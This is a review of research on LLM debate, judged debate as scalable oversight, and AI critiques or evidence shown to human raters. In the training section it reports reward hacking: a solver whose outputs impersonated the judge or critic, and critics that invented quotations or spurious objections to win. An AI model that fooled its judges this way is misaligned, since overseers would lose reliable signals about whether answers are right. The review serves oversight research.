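Different models make different mistakes, so a mixed team should have more to argue about. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied debates about logic puzzles in which each character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy who may lie or tell the truth. It also found that effective teams overturn a wrong consensus, and that a team's success depends mainly on its diversity and its members' reasoning ability. Pressure from the majority, however, discouraged agents from making corrections on their own.

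Debate can overturn wrong majorities and still score lower than voting. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 1.04 points below a vote on nine answers from the same three models (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and a second set of problems gave nearly the same deficit. Voting also benefits from the team's diversity, because models that make different mistakes rarely form a wrong majority. The rate at which debate overturns wrong majorities also omits the right majorities it overturns.

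Teams of four different models plus a duplicate of one did about as well in debate as in a vote of fifteen answers. The team that duplicated its weakest model scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU with debate than with the vote. This was the only significant win for debate among the mixed teams, and with so many comparisons it could easily be chance.

### A study in which debate came out ahead

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports that debate beat a plain vote with the same number of model calls. The task is to infer an attribute that a product's description does not state, such as the shape of a pendant, from the product's picture and title. On 1,610 examples, GPT-4o scored 85.7% with a single answer and 86.7% with a vote over ten answers. Two copies of GPT-4o debating for five rounds, which also takes ten calls, scored 87.9%.

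The debate figure is too high for a fair comparison. It combines the best score in each of five product categories, and those scores come from different rounds. Clothing, for example, did best after five rounds and food after two. Nobody could choose the best round for each category without seeing the test results. Elsewhere in the paper, the overall score after five rounds is 86.8%, although the category scores for that round average 87.2%. Depending on which is right, debate's lead over the vote at ten calls is 0.1 or 0.5 points, not 1.2.

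The shorter version is a better argument for debate. After a single exchange, using only four calls, the two copies scored 87.4%, and three repeated runs averaged 87.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4. This is about 0.8 points above the ten-call vote, for which there is only one result. The lead may be real, perhaps because one copy can point out a detail in the picture that the other missed. But the researchers recommend this length of debate after comparing several on the same test set, which tends to overstate the best score. From the third round on, debate between copies of GPT-4o spoiled more answers than it corrected.

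### Reading others against reflecting alone

A vote on independent answers controls for sampling but not for the chance to reconsider an answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) added a condition to isolate the effect of reading other agents. Three copies of a model answer a question and then revise their answers for as many rounds as in a debate, with the same prompt, but each sees only its own previous answer. This solitary reflection is a form of direct revision. The debate prompts are longer, though, and the study had no placebo condition with irrelevant messages from other agents.

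The researchers tested three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. They compared accuracy on questions with a reference answer and a fixed set of options, and only where every agent gave a readable answer. After three rounds of revision, debate beat a vote on the agents' first answers by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. These small gains don't conflict with Ferreira's result, because here the debate generated twelve answers and the vote counted only three. Debate was clearly better than reflection only for Llama, whose accuracy fell when its agents revised alone. For the other two models, the benefit of reading other agents' answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

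Debate had a much clearer effect on agreement. Compared with reflection, it raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. These unanimous errors are no worse for the vote than two-to-one errors, since two agents with the same wrong answer already outvote the third. But they matter to a supervisor who uses disagreement to decide which answers to check, because after a debate the agents often don't disagree when the answer is wrong.

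Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If *ρ* is the correlation between agents' correctness, three agents are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent ones. The value is 3 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

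Most of the agreement came from the minority switching to the majority's answer. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, and in those cases a vote would have picked the same answer without any discussion.

The agents did more than count votes, though. Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either only the final answers of agents that disagreed with it or their reasoning with the final line removed. The reasoning moved Qwen's preference towards the other answer about twice as far as the answers alone did (1.31 against 0.59 on a log-odds scale). This contradicts the assumption that every answer carries equal weight, although reasoning often reveals the answer even without its last line. The result also doesn't show that Qwen can tell good reasoning from bad.

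Many of the agents seem to have changed their answers before examining the argument in writing. The researchers made Qwen answer immediately after it read the other agents' messages. In 65.4% of the cases where it later changed its answer, this immediate answer already matched the new one. The figure was 22.3% for changes made during solitary reflection.

### Showing agents more or less of the discussion

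If argument helps, an agent that can read the whole discussion should judge the group's answer better than one that sees only the answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 models by adding a step after the debate in which agents could challenge the final answer and propose another. The agents saw the answer alone, the answer with the full discussion, or the answer with related passages from Wikipedia. In two control conditions, the researchers replaced the group's answer with an irrelevant or a wrong one written by a different model.

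Agents challenged 99% of the irrelevant answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so they could often reach a correct verdict. Seeing the discussion made them about 10% less likely to challenge the group's own answer, and 60% less likely on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. The Wikipedia passages made no noticeable difference.

Challenges had little effect on accuracy on the two knowledge tests, and on the two reasoning tests they made the answer worse in about 3% of cases. The results were similar whether agents had seen the answer alone, the discussion or the passages, so the extra information did not improve the revised answers. The discussion evidently made agents more willing to accept the answer without helping them correct it. Planted errors from another model may be easier to notice than errors that a group of Llama models had just agreed on, so the 75% probably overstates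 how well agents detect their own group's mistakes.

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied what agents shared during the debate. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 6.4 points when agents shared only their reasoning, not their final answers. It rose by 7.4 points when they drafted answers independently and then saw only each other's proposed solutions from the previous turn, with no discussion. The second change also removed the speaking order, in which later agents tended to polish the first agent's answer instead of offering their own. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from having more independent answers to vote on.

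## Debate before a judge

In *judged debate*, models argue in front of a separate judge, and researchers score the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that a judge who couldn't check an answer alone could still tell which side was right.

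When the output is a verdict, a second attempt is a second judgement. A judge who has followed a debate has also read several hundred extra words about the question and thought about it for longer, and a judge who answered beforehand has had a chance to reconsider. Researchers would have to ask the judge again without showing any argument to isolate the effect of retrying, and compare real arguments with arguments that don't indicate who is right to isolate the effect of content. Most experiments instead compare debate with other ways of informing the judge, and each comparison rules out only some explanations.

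### What each baseline rules out

- In direct answering, the judge answers the question without help. This measures what the judge already knows.
- With opening statements only, the judge sees a proposed answer and decides whether it is right, with no further argument. This is how an ordinary AI grader works. Adding one critique to the answer, but no rebuttals, measures what the critic's first statement contributes.
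- In *consultancy*, the judge hears a single advocate, whose side the researchers assign at random. This controls for reading an argument, but not for hearing both sides.
- In open consultancy, the advocate chooses which answer to defend.
- With two consultants, two advocates work independently. This brings the amount of computation closer to that of a debate.

On a question with two options, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right 50% of the time in assigned consultancy and as often as the consultant in open consultancy. Debate can therefore beat assigned consultancy simply because half of the consultants had to defend a falsehood.

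Early debate experiments found the clearest gains when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about a long text that only the debaters could read. Debate beat consultancy, but the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and was little better than direct answering.

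Hiding the text from the judge makes a second attempt an unlikely explanation for the gains, because the judge can't learn what an unseen passage says by thinking about the question again. But it also means the debaters mostly find and quote evidence, which is different from helping a supervisor who can see an answer but can't tell whether it is right.

### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied that problem with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competition programming problems, and the other two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. One copy of the stronger model proposed and defended an answer. Another copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the answer and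 the arguments, and ruled the answer right or wrong.

The main baseline was open consultancy, which kept the same answer and defence but had no critic. The measure was macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. If 74% of answers are right, that judge has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 42.

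The table gives the gain in macro-F1 points from adding a critic, first to a full consultancy and then to the bare answer. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | One critique minus answer alone | Judge checked, consultancy, % | Judge checked, debate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
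| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. Debate made no detectable difference to the other two pairs, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points there.

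Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

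The first condition, that the critic is better than the judge, nearly follows from arithmetic, because a judge that copied the critic's verdict would gain exactly the critic's lead. In the successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, a result that copying would also produce. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no real lead, so copying would have gained nothing. The second condition, that the judge checks the critic's argument, has no separate test, because no pair combined a better critic with a judge that failed to check. Showing the judge only "agree" or "disagree" would test whether it needs the critic's argument.

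### A stronger judge, a simpler prompt and a second consultant

The researchers reran the judge's part of the first pair on the same arguments, with a larger judge and with a simpler prompt. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| What the judge sees | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
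| Answer and its defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Answer and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

With one critique, the score is almost the same in all four columns, so debate's advantage shrinks only because the baselines improve. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own check. Removing those instructions raised the smaller judge's consultancy score by 8.2 points and cut debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points. About half of debate's original lead therefore came from a prompt that suited the baseline badly. The simpler prompt did not help every judge. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format.

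The larger judge is the same model as the critic. Replacing the smaller judge with it, without adding a critique, raised the score by 14.0 points, about three-quarters of what a critique added for the smaller judge. Ning and colleagues found the same with drafts, where most of the apparent correction came from having a stronger model work on the question. A critique still added 4.6 points for the larger judge. Since the critic was no more capable than this judge, some of that gain could come from having a second opinion. A vote over several of the judge's own verdicts would measure that effect.

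A supervisor who suspects the stronger model can't solve the problem by making it the judge. The smaller judge did benefit from a more capable critic. But this critic wasn't trained to win arguments and could agree with any answer it judged correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the judge could resist a deceptive critic.

To check whether debate won only because it used more computation, the researchers ran two consultants on the programming problems. Each consultant wrote and defended its own answer, and the judge ruled on both. The first Qwen pair scored 69.5 with one consultant and 71.7 with two, a difference within the noise, while a full debate scored 83.3. For the smaller Qwen pair, a second consultant lowered the score from 69.4 to 63.8, but debate had not improved that pair's score, so there was no gain to explain. The control therefore tests the computation explanation for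 only one of debate's three successes.

It also doesn't rule out a retry effect, even for that pair. The second consultant defends a different answer, so the judge never reconsiders the first one. A closer comparison would be a second, independent verdict on the same answer, or a placebo critique as long as the real one.

Rebuttals produced no measurable gain. In the successful pairs, judges that saw the full exchange agreed with judges that saw only the answer and the first critique in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers, a single independent critique worked as well as a debate and used less compute.

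Faults in the answer key can also distort such results. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong after a debate and 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which their audit found in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both end points, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test expected nine. A judge who accepted a correct program for this task was marked wrong.

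### People who judged before and after a debate

In experiments with human judges, the judges usually answer both before and after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 human judgements about ten technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a single consultant instead.

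In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited as judges equal numbers of people who accepted and who doubted the scientific consensus. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates between copies of GPT-4o, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

The table below separates right first answers from wrong ones to show where debate had its advantage. Its last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. For the COVID-19 study, it covers only participants with mainstream views, among whom debate had its clearest lead.

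| Study and condition | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | Right answers kept, % | Wrong answers corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | 56 | 41 |
| Carro, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 89 | 35 |
| Rahman, consultancy | 63.4 | 56.0 | 64 | 42 |
| Rahman, debate | 64.2 | 71.1 | 87 | 43 |

In both studies, people corrected about as many of their mistakes after a consultancy as after a debate. Debate did better because far fewer people abandoned a right answer. This fits the view that the main problem with consultancy is that half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer and nobody contradicts them.

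In the COVID-19 data, judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the truth and in 37% where it defended a falsehood. If those rates held for a consultant that chose its own side, it would need to choose the correct side roughly 70% of the time for judges to match their 70.1% accuracy with debate. Neither study included open consultancy, where the consultant makes that choice, so neither shows that debate is better than asking a model for its honest view.

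### What a second judgement could do by itself

Neither study reports a condition in which people answered twice with no argument in between. Without such a condition, regression to the mean can look like an effect of debate. If a group's first score is unusually low by chance, its second score will tend to be higher even if the debate didn't help.

In Carro and colleagues' main comparison, the debate group gained 16.3 percentage points and the consultancy group lost 2.5, a difference of 18.8. About ten of those points come from the debate group's lower starting score and only about nine from its higher final score. The final scores, 53 right out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy, are close enough that chance could explain the difference between them.

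Two other groups read debates in the same way and answered again before discussing the question with others. The three groups had 324 members in total, of whom 48.5% were right at first. If everyone in the 41.3% group had forgotten their first answer and chosen again, that group's expected gain would have been about 7 points. But few people seem to have chosen afresh, since only 4 of the 38 with right answers gave them up. If those four switches were random, the same rate of switching would have corrected about six wrong answers, for a net gain of 2 of the 16 points.

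Pooling the three groups removes most of the problem, because their combined starting point is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a lopsided split. The gain of 10 points is a better estimate of what debate did than the headline gain of 16, which comes from the group with the lowest start. (Taking the majority answer of three judges brought the final score to 62.5%.)

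People may still have improved just by thinking again. The closest test comes from Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions. In 225 of them, the consultant happened to defend the judge's first answer, so the judge had time to reconsider but heard no opposing case. Of the 135 judges who were right at first, 14 changed their minds, as did 17 of the 90 who were wrong, and accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. At those rates, the debate group's accuracy would have risen from 63.2% to 63.6%, but it reached 70.1%. This suggests that reconsidering explains little of the gain, though the control is only approximate because a supportive consultant may have kept some judges from switching when they would have done so on their own.

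The arguments themselves therefore probably did help people, most likely because they contained facts. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite. Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know and told participants not to look anything up. Both situations are more like the early experiments with a hidden text than like checking a visible program. Someone who has never heard of Concorde can learn from a debate that supersonic airliners carried passengers, but could also learn this from an encyclopaedia. Showing people the facts without the debate would separate the value of the information from the value of the debate. The next section covers experiments that give raters such evidence.

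### AI judges on the same questions

AI judges gained much less on Carro and colleagues' questions, although they started with far more knowledge. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other commercial models hardly changed.

Regression to the mean is not a serious concern for the commercial models. The researchers ran them without randomness, so asking the same question again should have produced almost the same answer. The changes must come from adding the debate to the prompt, although the experiment can't show whether the arguments or the mere presence of a long dispute caused them.

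The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Judges with a true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and those with a false one from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy moved both groups towards the middle, from 92% to 75% for judges with a true belief and from 11% to 21% for those with a false one. The researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so some of these shifts may reflect how the judges followed instructions rather than how they weighed arguments.

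### Training the debaters

The original proposal was to train models through debate, so that the prospect of facing a critic would make them more honest. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear increase in judges' accuracy from such training, on questions about a long text, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In 2026, two groups of researchers asked whether debate training also improves the answers themselves.

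In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate condition, the model in training also played a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The baseline used the same judge with no critic. To set an upper limit, the researchers trained another model with rewards from the answer key.

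Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed near that level. The baseline reached 72.6% and training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the peak with a critic recovered about 45% of the gap between them. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the gain over the baseline, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

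Besides adding a critic, the researchers slowed the solver's training. To keep the two-player training stable, they cut the learning rate by three quarters and trained the solver on only half of each batch. A solver that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn to fool a judge. Training the baseline at the same reduced rate, for long enough to match the solver's total updates, would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

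Some of the other results suggest that the critic mattered. In preliminary runs, an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, so showing the judge a critique was not enough by itself. Giving the judge more to read didn't help either. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the solver learned to exploit it even faster.

But the critiques were often poor. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to cap its statements at 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. A rebuttal by the solver, which had made no difference with the normal judge, then improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not help in judging finished answers, but their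 critics had not learned to bluff.

In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge. The critic fabricated errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. A critique can therefore help in training without giving the judge accurate information, possibly because a sound solution is the best defence against any opponent, honest or not. But such a critic would hinder a supervisor who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

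Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used the same two reference points: a solver that faced the judge without a critic, and a solver trained on the answer key. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections that the judge accepted.

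## Human raters given AI critiques or evidence

Human raters produce much of the feedback that developers use to train and test AI models. An AI critique or a set of sources may help raters find errors but, like a debate, it also gives them more to read and a chance to reconsider. To measure how much the critique or sources help, researchers therefore need to know how much raters improve with a second look alone.

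### A second look without help

In *Reflection or Re-Generation*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and language models answer the same questions twice. The second time, they could see an earlier answer but got no other help. The tasks were to estimate a film review's rating from 1 to 10, match an answer to a mathematics question with the reasoning behind it, and work out the order of events in a text. The last column of the table shows a majority vote over people's first answers.

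| Task and measure | People, first answer | People, second answer | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.431 | 1.997 | 1.750 |
| Mathematics, % correct | 83.0 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| Order of events, % correct | 38.2 | 40.0 | 44.8 |

People improved on their first answers by 17.8%, 6.0% and 4.7% on the three tasks. All five models in the main comparison got worse at rating films, and their accuracy on the other two tasks changed by 3% or less. The researchers also ran blind resampling as a control for the models. Revision was reliably better than resampling in one of 15 comparisons and reliably worse in six.

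The human gains are harder to interpret because the human experiments had no such control, and Tao and colleagues report no significance test for them. In the second pass, people revised other annotators' answers as well as their own, so some of the gain may come from reading a second opinion. Practice could also have helped, since only 10 to 15 people worked on each task and each saw many items. In all three tasks, a vote on the first answers did better than the average second answer, although a vote requires several people.

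Psychologists have studied second attempts more directly by asking for numerical guesses. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vanpaemel, who took part in a preregistered replication in 2014, reports the same result.

The gain comes from averaging, and the second guess does not have to be better than the first. Suppose that both guesses have a mean squared error of *σ*², and that *ρ* measures how closely their errors agree, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The mean squared error of the average is

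$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If *ρ* is 0.8, averaging the two guesses removes 10% of the error. Averaging is the counterpart of taking a majority vote over a model's repeated samples, and it helps less when the second guess repeats the mistakes of the first.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) told people to assume their first guess was wrong, to make their second guess more useful. Everyone got the same instruction, and it didn't say what was wrong with the guess, so it works much like a placebo critique. According to The Psychologist, averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for people who simply guessed twice.

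White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, dispute that the instruction helped. People who repeat their first guess gain nothing from averaging, and they may repeat it when they sense that they can't improve on it. When White and Antonakis used measures of accuracy that did not depend on the share of repeated guesses, the difference between the two groups disappeared. The benefit of averaging itself is not in dispute. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight studies that support it, including White and Antonakis's.

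### Planted flaws and suggested critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques from their model helped people find flaws in summaries. This experiment was separate from their one on rewriting summaries. Labellers read a summary and listed every flaw they could find. Half also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, ranked by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click.

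With the model's suggestions, labellers reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They reported flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But labellers who believed whatever the model suggested would have produced the same pattern.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and to record the flaw. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain is 18 points with a standard error of about 7.

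The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other labellers' critiques were valid. When labellers had help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the share of critiques judged valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it).

Planting a flaw provides an answer key for a task that normally lacks one. It can't show how often raters wrongly mark down good work, because that requires answers known to be sound. The errors people plant may also differ from the ones models make.

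Saunders and colleagues did not show any group irrelevant critiques. A list of eight critiques implies that something is wrong with the summary, gives examples of what counts as a flaw, and may encourage a labeller to keep looking. Critiques of other summaries would have controlled for these effects and shown how often labellers adopt a suggestion that doesn't apply.

The information in the critiques is still the most likely explanation for most of the gain. Assisted labellers took most of their critiques directly from the model and edited only 15% of those. But some labellers might have found the same flaws if they had just been prompted to look harder, so counting adopted critiques can't show how much of the 18-point gain came from the information.

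*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* applied the method to code in 2024 with a stronger critic, CriticGPT. Contractors planted bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. To make the bugs harder to find, they checked that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

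The same study compared second ratings made with and without a critique, using ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a second person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate sample, people who gave a second rating without a critique rated 6% of the answers similarly poorly.

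The groups differed in which answers they checked as well as in whether they read a critique. The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, and raters marked down only those it flagged, the 24% would amount to 6% of all answers, the same as for unaided raters. CriticGPT would then have helped by directing raters to the answers more likely to have problems, and its explanations might have added nothing. Having other raters check the flagged answers without seeing the critiques would separate these two benefits.

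### Evidence, reasoning and judgements

Instead of giving raters a complete critique or nothing, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed different groups different parts of the AI's work. The task was to decide whether individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. Raters could search the web, and so could the researchers' AI fact-checker, which worked in five steps:

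1. It split the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searched the web for information about each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations as evidence.
4. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim.
5. It judged each claim and then the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence. They took the majority judgement as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave that answer as its confidence. Over 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time. A majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of those, so it made sense to leave them to people.

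The researchers then tested which kind of help improved people's judgement on these 280 sentences. They divided raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI help. Eight groups saw different combinations of search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite conclusions, much like a single-round debate.

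The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's judgement right | AI's judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | – | – |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
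| Two opposed outputs | 64.9 | – | – |

(One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical analysis uses 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown in the last two columns.)

Only search results with selected evidence produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. Extra reading and time are unlikely to explain the improvement, because raters who saw search results alone spent the longest on each sentence and barely improved. The evidence consisted of quotations from those same search results, which suggests that raters benefited from having the relevant passages picked out for them.

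The result is less secure than it looks. Accuracy did not differ significantly between raters shown evidence and raters shown only search results. With nine forms of help to compare, chance would produce at least one difference as large as the one for evidence about one time in five. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate raters, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

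### When the content misleads

People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements improved by only 2.5 points on average, because two larger effects partly cancelled out. Their accuracy was about 15 points higher than that of unaided raters when the AI was right, and about 16 points lower when it was wrong. The drop is due to *over-reliance*, in which raters follow wrong assistance and do worse than they would alone.

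Over-reliance is a content effect with the wrong sign. The reasoning changed people's minds, and the direction depended on whether it was correct.

The average effect therefore depends on how often the AI happens to be right. If *a* is the share of sentences it judges correctly, *G* is the gain on those sentences and *H* is the loss on the others, the overall change in raters' accuracy is

$$aG-(1-a)H$$

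With the values above, the change is zero when the AI is right 53% of the time. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, raters would appear to improve by nearly 12 points but would catch fewer of its errors than they would alone.

Showing the overall judgement with a confidence score also led to significant over-reliance, even without the evidence or reasoning. Showing the judgement alone did not significantly lower accuracy. The two opposed outputs did not mislead raters, but they also did not help when the AI's own judgement was right. Raters may have ignored much of this material, which was twice as long as any other kind of help.

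On sentences that the AI misjudged, unaided raters scored 67.1% with a bonus for accuracy and 61.4% without it. Raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgements still did significantly worse there than unaided raters with the bonus.

### Practice closes the gap

Jain and colleagues report that showing raters evidence also improved the combined system, in which the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and raters decided the rest by vote. The system was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who saw evidence. However, the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part.

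A further round gave unaided raters the same advantage. By then the pool had more experience with fact-checking, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly more than the gain from evidence in the earlier comparison. The combined system now scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence, so most of evidence's apparent benefit to the system may have come from practice.

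The complete display, including the AI's confidence, lowered practised raters' accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Skilled raters make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and have more right answers for it to overturn, so help that improves beginners' accuracy can reduce it once they have practised.

### Arguments for both answers

Showing people the case for each answer might make them less inclined to follow the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each person answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers, collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read the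 model's arguments for both options before the discussion.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the discussion, but accepting all the model's initial answers would have scored 75%. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and those who had not reached 69%, but the arguments did not reliably increase the overall improvement.

The arguments seemed to reduce over-reliance. People who read them moved less towards the model's initial answer, and they were more often right on the questions where that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs replicating. Reading both arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate, probably because it made them doubt a model that was usually right.

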